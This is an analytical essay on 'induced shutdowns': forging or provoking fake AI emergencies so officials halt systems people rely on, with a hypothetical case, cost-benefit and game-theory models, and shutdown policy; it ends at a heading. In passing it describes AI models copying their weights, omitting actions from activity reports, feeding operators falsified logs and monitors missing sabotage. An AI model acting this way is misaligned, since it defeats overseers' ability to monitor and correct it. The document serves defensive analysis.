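# Fabricated warning signs and induced shutdowns as an attack on AI-dependent societies

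## How a fake AI incident could shut down real AI systems

In an induced shutdown, an attacker deceives a target into halting AI systems that people are using. The halt may be ordered or voluntary, and may affect anything from one model to many data centres. The attacker creates a staged incident, an apparent AI emergency that is either faked or deliberately provoked, and waits for the target's officials to follow their own safety rules. The result is a denial of service, the security term for an attack that makes a system unavailable to its users without needing to steal or destroy anything. This matters now because AI companies are building emergency stops and legislators want to require them. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a state or anyone else staging an AI incident to force a halt.

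In a hypothetical case, a company runs a general-purpose model, Tern, in several data centres. Hospitals use it to schedule operations, banks use it to screen payments, and many software firms use it to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Late on a Thursday, a reporter and a government incident desk each receive the same package. It contains server logs showing several hundred gigabytes being transferred from one data centre to rented machines abroad. The amount matches the size of Tern's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them and enough hardware can run a copy. The package also includes a supposedly leaked memo in which a safety engineer warns managers that Tern started the transfer itself and left it out of its own activity report. A manager replies that the news should wait until Monday. The logs and memo are forged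 and Tern has done nothing unusual, but it is shut down by noon on Friday.

### From the signal to the restart

The chain from the forgery to the return of normal service has six links: the signal, the channel that carries it, the people who assess it, the decision to shut down, the shutdown and the restart.

The fake signal has to resemble what people already fear, and published research is a fair guide to that. The fear in this case is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer and operator did not intend and they cannot readily stop it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven indicators of loss of control, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. They report that researchers have already documented models copying their weights to external servers. They also propose a scale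 of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control mechanisms have fundamentally failed). The criteria for level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment. The Tern package meets both of these criteria with two documents. This is not a flaw in the scale, because any list that helps people recognise an emergency will also help a forger imitate one.

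The fabricated signal must then reach somebody who can act on it. Tern's attacker sent the same package to the press and the incident desk, so when the reporter called the ministry for comment, each side seemed to corroborate the other. Independent confirmation would require agreement between sources that one attacker could not corrupt with a single act, such as the developer's logs and a network carrier's traffic records.

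Tern's developer holds the best records, but the assessors have reason to doubt them because the developer also has the most to gain from a denial. The theory of loss of control gives them another reason. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a rogue agent feeds its operator falsified logs, so that the operator's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. An official who has that scenario in mind will think that a rogue Tern would have produced clean logs too, and will give very little weight to the developer's strongest evidence.

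Government assessors have had little practice. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and hardly at all with response. Tkeshelashvili and Verma's working group reported that policymakers lack a general awareness of what loss of control is. Britain's AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that government must be able to "establish quickly what has gone wrong" when agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The plans for doing so, which involve the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, were still at an early stage.

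A halt depends on a trigger, the event or evidence that a rule or an official treats as grounds for stopping a system. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that whoever decides may have to do so before all the information is in. Public opinion pushes towards a halt, and an official who wrongly waited would find few defenders. Frazier and Klaassen cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

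Whether a fake incident shuts down a real system depends largely on what responders must do when they are unsure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads its models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default for a single agent, since a needless pause does little harm. If the same default applied to a model that hospitals rely on, an attacker could force a pause by keeping responders unsure for half an hour, without convincing anyone that the danger was real. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and with those in place the attacker would only have to fool the detector.

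The damage from a halt depends on which systems are shut down and on the restart, which could account for most of it. Somebody has to certify that Tern is safe, and no search can establish that an escaped copy does not exist. A British clause proposed in Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would require a post-mortem, including steps to prevent a recurrence, before a data centre could resume. That is reasonable after a real emergency, but after a fake one there is no fault to repair, and the developer must somehow demonstrate its absence while the disruption continues without further effort from the attacker.

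### Four routes to a false emergency

An attacker who forges evidence, as in the Tern example, does not need access to the model. The attacker needs to know what the developer's logs and memos look like, which a former employee or an earlier data theft could reveal, and needs a recipient who will take the forgeries seriously. Errors in the documents can expose the forgery, such as wrong server names, impossible timestamps, or work attributed to an engineer who was on leave. Outside records can also expose it. Several hundred gigabytes cannot leave a building without crossing equipment that other companies own, so the story becomes doubtful if the carrier's records show no such traffic. A careful forger would therefore allege something that would leave fewer outside records, such as the model deceiving its testers.

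An attacker can instead make the model really misbehave, though this takes more skill and access. One method is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips chosen examples into the model's training data. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a poisoned model can pass its standard evaluations, earn its operators' trust and go wrong only under conditions that the attacker selected. An attacker can also use stolen credentials or a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests to get help that the model's safeguards should refuse. OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) summarises findings by the security firm CrowdStrike that adversaries are already targeting companies' autonomous agents, resulting in breaches and credential theft.

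Such an incident would pass every test for forgery, since the logs are authentic and the model did do what they record. Evidence of the attack would be in the training data, the account or the prompt that set off the behaviour. To find it, investigators need logs that tie each action to a particular system or user, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. A halt may also be right in this case, because a model under an intruder's influence is dangerous whatever the intruder's purpose. But the deception is about the cause, which affects how much needs to be shut down. If officials believe that Tern went wrong by itself, they will want every copy off, whereas if they know that someone stole one customer's credentials, revoking those may be enough.

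The easiest way to fake an AI incident is to present a real but minor flaw as a grave one. The attacker needs a genuine finding, a platform and an audience that will not read the original. Suitable findings are plentiful. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, specially designed for the purpose, with ten trials of each. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught half of them and reliably detected only 8. If an attacker leaves out "simulated" and "specially designed", a developer's candid test result can be presented as evidence that half of all AI sabotage goes undetected. Forensic examination will not expose the deception, because the evidence is genuine. An assessor can compare the claim with the original finding, and perhaps establish who paid to publicise it and when. Proof of intent will be rare, because bad journalism and sincere alarm can distort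 a finding in the same way. These attacks also penalise developers for publishing their test results.

Finally, an attacker can forge the stop order itself, either by impersonating the authority that gives such orders or by stealing the credentials or cryptographic keys that authenticate them. This bypasses the signal, the assessment and the decision, because the operator simply obeys. More automatic shutdown mechanisms are more attractive targets. In 2024 Slashdot summarised a proposal for chips that would slow or stop without a periodically renewed licence. The proposal included a warning that cybercriminals might exploit such a switch if designers got it wrong. Nitzberg suggested to Hall a keep-alive signal, a message that each chip must receive every minute to go on working. An attacker could stop the chips just by blocking that message, which would be a denial-of-service attack with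 no deception involved. A forged order tends to leave a clear trace and to be short-lived, since the supposed sender can disown it as soon as the operator rings back on a number known to be good. Sobel's clause would require secure channels for shutdown directions.

### What can be switched off

Stopping an AI system can mean anything from ending one conversation to cutting power to a building. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the options by the level at which somebody intervenes. It notes that every level has both targeted and broad options, and that the party able to act may not be the one that built or owns the technology.

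| Level | Narrow halt | Broad halt | Who can act | Who else a broad halt hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of a type | Data-centre operator; a licensing authority if chips need licences | Everyone computing on those chips |
| Data centre | Shut down some servers | Cut power to the site | Operator; utility or grid operator | All tenants, including those with no AI |
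| Model access | Stop one session, agent or account | Suspend the model for all customers | Developer; the business deploying it | Every customer of the model |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Cloud provider; carriers and internet exchanges | Anyone sharing the connections |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down a system as technically fairly straightforward if it stays inside known data centres, although Colgan and colleagues point out that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Collateral damage is the harder problem. It grows with the breadth of the shutdown because unrelated work shares the same chips, buildings and cables, and because other services depend on the AI's output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI-run processes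 cross organisational boundaries and support essential services, so interrupting them can itself create a greater hazard. Shutting down one bank's Tern agent disrupts that bank, but shutting down Tern everywhere means that hospitals lose their schedules on the same day that banks lose their payment screening, and whoever would normally help is busy. Even a narrow order can cause a broad shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts how a June 2026 US order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models became a de facto global shutdown because the company could not verify its users' nationality at scale.

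An attacker can influence how broad the response is by choosing which lie to tell. A story about an agent misbehaving at one customer is likely to lead to a narrow response. In the Tern story, a copy is outside the developer's data centres, so suspending the original would not stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that an escaped agent may call for a combination of broader measures. Officials will not find the copy because it doesn't exist, but anyone who already believes in it will think it is well hidden.

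Operators can choose a graduated response between doing nothing and a full halt, such as throttling or isolating a system while checks continue. Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses, which start with monitoring and include revoking credentials and shutting down the model. They put disconnection from the electrical grid last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

### The powers now under discussion

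In the United States the idea has support from both parties. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that when President Trump was asked in April 2026 whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch (an emergency stop), he answered that "there should be". McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, lists three bills that followed in Congress: the AI Kill Switch Act in late July, the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September and the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. In Britain, IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power to shut down data centres, and that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar one in September. The British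 government refused. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reports that the Cabinet Office said on 11 September that it "cannot simply turn AI off". On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

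### Who might try it

A rival state has the most obvious motive. If a country's economy and armed forces run on AI, a shutdown would hurt that country but not its rival, and a forged leak is far easier to deny than a missile strike. There is little direct evidence that states intend to do this. Feldgoise's colleagues at the Georgetown centre mention that observers have linked local resistance to American data centres to Chinese influence campaigns, but caution that this is not necessarily evidence of a coordinated effort. Even if the link is real, stirring up opposition to data centres is very different from faking an emergency.

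Saboteurs and profit-seekers want damage or money. Someone who had bet against the developer's shares would gain from the first headline, whether or not a halt followed. A fraud gang would gain from the hours in which banks screened payments without Tern, and an extortionist could threaten to send the package. This is inference from how such people make money elsewhere. The criminals CrowdStrike tracks break into AI agents to steal credentials and plant malware, and nobody has shown them trying to get the agents switched off.

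The last group is interest groups, both commercial and campaigning. A competitor could pick up Tern's customers during the outage. A campaign that wants AI development stopped could get a pause, and a precedent for the next one. Advocacy becomes an attack only when someone invents the evidence or knowingly inflates it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* openly describes how that campaign group worked with Sobel on the amendment, and lobbying of this sort is lawful and done under the group's own name. Commercial interests also discourage shutdowns, probably more strongly than they encourage them. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs the company that carries it out.

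### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a trigger that fires when there is no real emergency, whether by accident or, as in the Tern halt, by design. A missed alarm is a real emergency that fails to produce a halt. Checking a warning before acting on it protects against false alarms, but this verification delay can turn a real warning into a missed alarm if the danger spreads in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues list failure to agree quickly enough that control is gone as one way a shutdown can fail, and they warn that a capable AI system could cause this by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order. A forger would target the same officials, but to make them order a shutdown that isn't needed.

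Claims that an AI incident was staged can do harm even when the incident was real. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, DW reported unsubstantiated claims that the break-in was a stunt to raise the platform's profile. A developer that wanted to keep a dangerous model running could create the same kind of doubt just by calling the evidence against its model a forgery.

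## When faking an alarm pays the attacker

How sure an official with the Tern package needs to be before ordering a halt depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed alarm would each cause. Let C be the harm a halt causes, whether or not the emergency is real, L the harm it averts if the emergency is real, and q the probability that it is real. Carrying on causes no harm if the alarm is false and L if it is genuine, so its expected harm is q × L. A halt is worth it when q × L > C, or equivalently when q > C/L. The ratio C/L is the halt threshold.

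Meteorologists have long used this rule to think about when a warning is worth acting on. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. A wasted run costs the villagers $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and losing three sheep costs $600, so the threshold is 10%. The boy should call for help even if he is 85% sure there is no wolf, and as many as nine in ten of his warnings could be false without his doing anything wrong. Likewise, a government with a low halt threshold has to accept that many of its halts will prove needless.

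L covers only the harm that a halt would prevent, so it is easy to overstate. In the Tern story, a halt would not stop the escaped copy, so L is small and the threshold is high, however frightening the story is.

### How staged incidents dilute a real warning

To estimate q, the official has to consider what else could have set off the alarm. Suppose that genuine emergencies happen g times a year and that each has a chance d of setting it off. Innocent oddities, such as a corrupted log or a misread test, happen b times a year, each with a chance e. Staged incidents happen s times a year, each with a chance φ. The probability that an alarm is genuine is the genuine alarms' share of all alarms:

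q = g·d / (g·d + b·e + s·φ)

Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is one genuine emergency every fifty years (g = 0.02), with a 90% chance of detection (d = 0.9). There are also ten oddities a year (b = 10), of which one in a thousand sets off the alarm (e = 0.001), and the halt threshold is 30%. Without an attacker, 0.018 of the 0.028 alarms expected each year are genuine, so q is 64% and the official should halt. If an attacker stages an incident every ten years (s = 0.1) and sets off the alarm half the time (φ = 0.5), this adds 0.05 false alarms a year. q falls to 23% and the official should no longer halt, even though the detector still catches 90% of genuine emergencies.

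The attacker can therefore gain either by causing a halt or by making officials disbelieve real alarms. Suppose that halting in a real emergency averts 100 units of harm and that any halt causes a loss of 30. Without an attacker, the alarm is worth 0.96 units a year to the target, about half of the 2 units of harm that emergencies would otherwise cause. If an official keeps halting at every alarm after the attacker arrives, the target is 0.54 units a year worse off than with no alarm at all. If the official learns to ignore the alarm, the target avoids that loss but gets no protection.

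Security researchers have modelled something close to the second kind of win in industrial control systems, where they call it informational denial of service. In *RADAMS* (2021), an attacker mixes real attacks with feints meant only to set off alerts. Feints need fewer resources than real attacks and do little damage, but they use up the attention that operators need for the real ones. A related model, *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021), assumes that an alert can show operators details such as an attack's location, but not whether it is a feint. The parallel with AI emergencies isn't exact, because a stream of alerts wears those operators out, whereas an official who sees one alarm in a decade is merely doubtful. But the attacker has a similar incentive in both cases, since a convincing fake can take far fewer resources than a real attack.

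People may also stop listening sooner than they should. Aesop's villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, but given the costs Roulston and Smith assign, they should have tolerated more. If compliance falls as false alarms rise, it can make sense to warn less often. In one simple version of their model, the best threshold for issuing a warning is a probability of about 58%, even when responding costs almost nothing compared with the possible loss. But when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, as is probably true of AI emergencies, warning less often reduces the expected cost by less than 5%. An attacker, unlike the wolf, may well also know the government's threshold.

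### A game against someone who knows the rules

The calculation so far assumes that attacks happen at a fixed rate, like bad weather. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this kind of mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Decision theory is enough for deciding whether to stay at home when it might rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed when the police might be patrolling is in a game against a rational opponent.

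Let h be the chance that an alarm leads to a halt, V the attacker's gain from a halt, and K the cost of the attempt, including the risk of exposure. A rational attacker stages an incident only if the expected gain, φ·h·V, is greater than K. With K = 1, V = 20 and φ = 0.5, this condition holds whenever officials act on more than 10% of alarms.

If officials halt at every alarm, each attempt costs the attacker 1 and brings in 10 on average, so the attacker keeps faking until most alarms are false. Officials then do better to ignore alarms. Once they do, faking loses money and the attacker stops, so alarms become 64% reliable again and officials should go back to halting. Neither side can settle on a fixed policy, but they can settle on what game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, where each side acts often enough that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Here the attacker stages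 about 0.064 incidents a year, or one every sixteen years, which lowers q to exactly 30%. Officials halt on 10% of alarms, which reduces the attacker's expected profit to zero.

The detector still catches 90% of genuine emergencies, but officials act on only a tenth of those alarms, so 91% of genuine emergencies don't lead to a halt, compared with 10% if there were no attacker. The alarm has become worthless, because at the threshold officials are no better off halting than carrying on. Almost all of the harm comes from officials disbelieving genuine alarms, since successful fakes cause only about one shutdown every 310 years.

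It is more natural to read h as the attacker's uncertainty about which alarms will convince which officials, because no government will choose its response to an alarm at random.

The argument has the form of an inspection game, in which an inspector sees an imperfect signal of whether someone has broken the rules and decides whether to raise the alarm. Unlike the cheat in an inspection game, this attacker wants the alarm raised. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a related game, in which a defender who cannot be certain who attacked must decide whom to punish. It finds that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, which makes them bolder too. It also finds that the most aggressive attackers are the most likely to attract imitators. One of its examples is the hack of the 2018 Winter Olympics,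 which American officials attributed to Russian military intelligence using North Korean internet addresses.

In a staged AI incident the obvious suspect is the model, so people would be less likely to suspect a forger if the model had a record of real misbehaviour. Baliga and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the formula is consistent with it, since the equilibrium rate of faking more than doubles if genuine emergencies become twice as frequent. The table shows how the equilibrium responds to this and other changes, assuming the attacker can fake alarms as often as it likes.

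| Change from the example | Staged incidents per year | Alarms that lead to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 10% |
| Attacker's cost K doubles | 0.064 | 20% |
| Attacker's gain V halves | 0.064 | 20% |
| Fakes are half as likely to set off the alarm | 0.128 | 20% |
| Genuine emergencies are twice as frequent | 0.148 | 10% |
| Halt threshold falls from 30% to 10% | 0.304 | 10% |

Doubling the attacker's cost does not change the number of fakes. This follows from Tsebelis's best-known result, that in a mixed equilibrium a change in one player's payoffs alters the other player's behaviour. Heavier penalties for forgers would still be useful, because doubling the cost would let officials believe twice as many alarms. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accept Tsebelis's criticism of decision theory but look more closely at when the result about payoffs holds. One limit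 is that it applies only while faking can benefit the attacker. If φ·V is less than K, the attacker gives up even when every alarm leads to a halt. In the example, that would require K to rise to 10, V to fall to 2, or φ to fall to 5%. Independent confirmation mainly lowers φ.

Making halts less damaging to the target probably also reduces the attacker's gain, so the last row is not necessarily an argument against doing so. If a graduated response cut both C and V to a third, officials could act on 30% of alarms.

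The outcome also depends heavily on how bad the official expects a real emergency to be. An official who thinks that L is a hundred times C has a halt threshold of 1%. The attacker would need to stage about 3.5 incidents a year to make that official ignore an alarm, which few attackers could keep up. The official should therefore halt every time, and the attacker should fake an alarm at every opportunity. So people who act rationally on their beliefs will suffer mostly from induced shutdowns if they expect catastrophe, and mostly from missed alarms if they expect moderate harm.

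Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance deters more attacks, although the best policy may be a milder response when the evidence is ambiguous. In the example, a binding promise to act on slightly fewer than 10% of alarms would remove the reason to fake them and restore about a tenth of the alarm's value. But officials would then have to ignore about nine in ten alarms that they had good reason to think genuine, and it is hard to imagine a minister defending that. Existing rules favor acting on more alarms. OpenAI's half-hour rule, which Axios describes, puts h close to 1 for any alarm that stays unresolved.

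Nobody has yet confirmed a staged AI incident, but this is weak evidence about s, because at the equilibrium rate there would be an 83% chance of seeing none in three years. Most of the powers that would make faking worthwhile are also still in draft.

### Why a rival state might want to try

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will try to stop each other's AI. It describes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would have reason to do this because AI that does AI research by itself might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and they could not trust a promise not to exploit it. Sabotage is also feasible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*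 (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that security at most labs is lax, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%); it would then carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months (60%); and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). These multiply to about 25%. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, assumes the motive and says China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. This is better evidence of how American hawks see China than of China's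 plans.

None of these sources describes faking an emergency so that the target shuts itself down. Delaney comes closest, remarking that China might insert malicious code into American training runs "or claim that they have done so", which could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive uses. Such a false claim would take almost no effort, and would work because the target could not easily rule it out. But the aim there is distrust, and it is an inference that the same tactic could induce a shutdown.

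An attacker has decent reasons to fake an alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja quote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which observes that halting its own AI development is essentially as bad for a state as having a rival sabotage it. Rehman and colleagues mean this as an objection to MAIM, since a state with nothing to lose by carrying on will carry on. But it also means that a saboteur gains as much from a halt the target orders for itself as from an attack. Delaney also notes that the United States could give in to sabotage without admitting it, by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. A staged incident would give it safety worries to cite. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, which would leave states with only the dangerous option of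 threatening missile attacks. Deceiving officials would then look more attractive, because it doesn't require breaking into a well-defended data centre.

The inference also has weak points. MAIM is about projects approaching superintelligence, whereas a halt stops systems people already use. Suspending Tern for its customers would cost its developer money but might not delay the next model, and could even free up chips for training it. Only a halt that covered whole data centres would reliably cause the delay the saboteur wants.

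A successful fake is also useless as a threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the regime as using the threat of sabotage to coerce rivals into limiting their AI development, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A target that believes its own model misbehaved doesn't learn that it has crossed one. A state might therefore stage an incident to cause delay, but if it wants a negotiated slowdown, it would do better to let the target recognise the sabotage.

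AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that a state would use disinformation to understate its own progress and avoid being attacked by its rival. This is compatible with faking an emergency in the other country's systems, but it shows that the published debate has been about other deceptions.

### Reasons the attack may not pay

The most familiar objection to MAIM is that fear of retaliation could deter sabotage, and it applies to staged incidents too. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. But a staged incident gives the target much weaker grounds for retaliating, because its own officials gave the order that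 did the damage.

The target also has to find the right culprit. In 1998 the Pentagon attributed a series of intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. As Baliga and colleagues recount, the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Attribution also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of correct attribution, so K can be small even when the penalty is large. Suppose a forgery takes 0.2 units of effort and the penalty for being caught is 20, as much as the attacker hopes to gain. A 4% chance of being caught then gives the K of 1 used above. To deter an attacker who expects every alarm to lead to a halt, the chance would have to be about 49%.

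Proving that a warning sign was forged is easier than finding out who forged it, but it does less to deter attackers. Once investigators prove that the Tern logs are fake, the halt can end and V shrinks. If they never learn who made the logs, the attacker loses nothing but the effort. The next official to receive a leaked log will also remember the hoax, so an attacker who mainly wants real alarms to be disbelieved may be happy for the fake to be exposed.

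The attacker may depend on the model it wants stopped. According to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign had used the company's own model for 80 to 90% of the work. The National Institute for Public Policy says that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. A halt would take away the hackers' tool and the developers' source of training data. But a state that chose the date of an outage could plan around it, so this dependence is a stronger reason to avoid a long halt than a short one. The more serious risk for the attacker may be that a convincing story about one model escaping could frighten governments everywhere, including its own, into restricting similar systems.

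Users can also switch models. If Tern's hospitals and banks could move to another developer's model within an hour, the halt would hardly hurt the country. Several proposals to make AI systems more resilient would therefore reduce V, although none is about faked alarms. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win a race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Analysts at RAND add that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. Switching helps less if the halt covers shared chips or data centres, or if the story makes officials suspect every model of the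 same type.

A staged incident is therefore most attractive to a state when a halt would be broad and hard to reverse, the target has no substitutes ready, and the attacker has its own AI supply. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and for the same reason it has less of an AI industry to lose if the scare spreads.

### Campaigners, competitors and short sellers

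An interest group has less to gain than a state, but its costs can be even lower. For example, a campaign might exaggerate a genuine test result. If it gains 5 from a halt instead of 20 and has only a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, but spends just 0.05 on the attempt, it breaks even when officials act on 10% of alarms, as the state did, so a government that considered only foreign intelligence services would miss this threat.

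The components of K also vary by attacker. A campaign group is unlikely to face military retaliation, but it depends on its reputation and has to operate under the target country's laws. Exposure could destroy it and would hurt honest groups that share its cause. An established organisation therefore has a high K for outright forgery and a much lower K for exaggeration, which it can blame on haste or a journalist's headline. K is also lower for someone acting alone in the name of the cause, who has less to lose.

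If Tern's customers can easily switch to another model, a shutdown harms the country less but sends more business to Tern's competitors. Resilience that makes the attack pointless for a rival state could therefore make it more profitable for a rival company, unless the scare spreads to that company's own product.

A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, may not need officials to halt anything. Investors can react sharply to AI news. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that Nvidia lost roughly $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model. That news was genuine, but a false report of an escaped model might also move prices for a few hours. The attacker's condition then needs another term, W, for what the attacker gains from the alarm itself, whatever officials do next. Faking pays when φ × (h·V + W) is greater than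 K. With φ = 0.5 and K = 1, any W above 2 makes faking profitable even if officials never halt anything. A government can't deter such an attacker by being more sceptical, which lowers h. It can only make fakes less likely to set off the alarm or make the people behind them easier to catch.

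## How much checking to require before a halt

Stricter checks catch more forgeries but also reject more real warnings. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with a similar trade-off, and Feldgoise and colleagues point to those systems as a precedent for AI kill switches.

### Voting among sensors

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and a second, IEC 61511, covers those in the process industries. Under a k-out-of-n rule, a plant shuts down when at least k of its n sensors report danger. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline with three pressure sensors and two shut-off valves. Two of the three sensors must agree that the pressure is too high, and then either valve can stop the flow by itself.

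Requiring fewer devices to agree before a trip (a lower k) catches more real emergencies but causes more false trips. In Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), adding a second device that can also trip the system alone cuts missed trips from 3.3% of emergencies to 0.14%, but doubles the rate of false trips. IEC 61511 also requires designers to set a maximum rate for false trips. Ye's reasons for limiting them include lost production, the chance of human error at every restart, and the risk that operators who stop trusting a safety system will bypass it.

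Suppose that three sources could confirm the Tern story: the developer's logs, a network carrier's records and an outside evaluator's tests. Each confirms a real emergency 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a fake 30% of the time. If the sources are independent, a one-of-three rule misses a real emergency only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. A two-of-three rule detects a real emergency with a probability of 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97%. The last column of the table starts from the 23% chance of a real emergency in the earlier example with an attacker.

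| Rule for halting | Real emergencies that cause a halt | Fakes that cause a halt | Chance that the emergency is real, given a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 90% | 30% | 47% |
| One of three | 99.9% | 66% | 31% |
| Two of three | 97% | 22% | 57% |
| Three of three | 73% | 3% | 89% |
| Any of these rules, if all three sources draw on one log | 90% | 30% | 47% |

The number of confirmations to require depends on the halt threshold. A warning has a 28% chance of being real if exactly two of the three sources confirm it, and about a 2% chance if only one does. An official with a threshold of 30% should require all three confirmations, and one with a threshold of 10% should require two. An official who expects catastrophe and has a threshold of 1% should halt on a single confirmation, and will also halt for two-thirds of fakes.

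The last row shows what happens when the sources are not independent. If the carrier and the evaluator both rely on the developer's log, or if one informant has briefed all three, a single forgery fools them all and the extra votes add nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and measure it with β, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its backups. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) includes a term for it in its formulas for the failure probability of redundant systems. Ye notes that sensors rarely fail together by chance, so under any rule requiring two or more votes, the false-trip rate is roughly β times that of a single sensor. Once a system requires two votes, reducing what the sensors have in common therefore prevents more false trips than requiring a third vote.

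Designers tend to underestimate β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They put β at 11 to 20% for different kinds of equipment, where an industry handbook had suggested 5 to 7%. Their figures are for failures to act in an emergency, and β for false trips may differ. If β were 15% for fakes in the Tern example, about 6% of them would get past three-of-three, instead of 3%. The true share is probably higher still, because an attacker looks for shared weaknesses rather than hitting them by chance, as accidents do.

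Someone who tampers with a fail-safe system can stop a plant without faking a dangerous reading, as an attack on a refinery did unintentionally in 2017. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that a Russian government programmer and others installed malware called Triton on the refinery's safety system. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the malware copied itself to other safety controllers of the same make within hours. The attackers allegedly meant to disable the safety system while it appeared to work normally, but the malware caused faults that triggered two emergency shutdowns.

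### How long to keep checking

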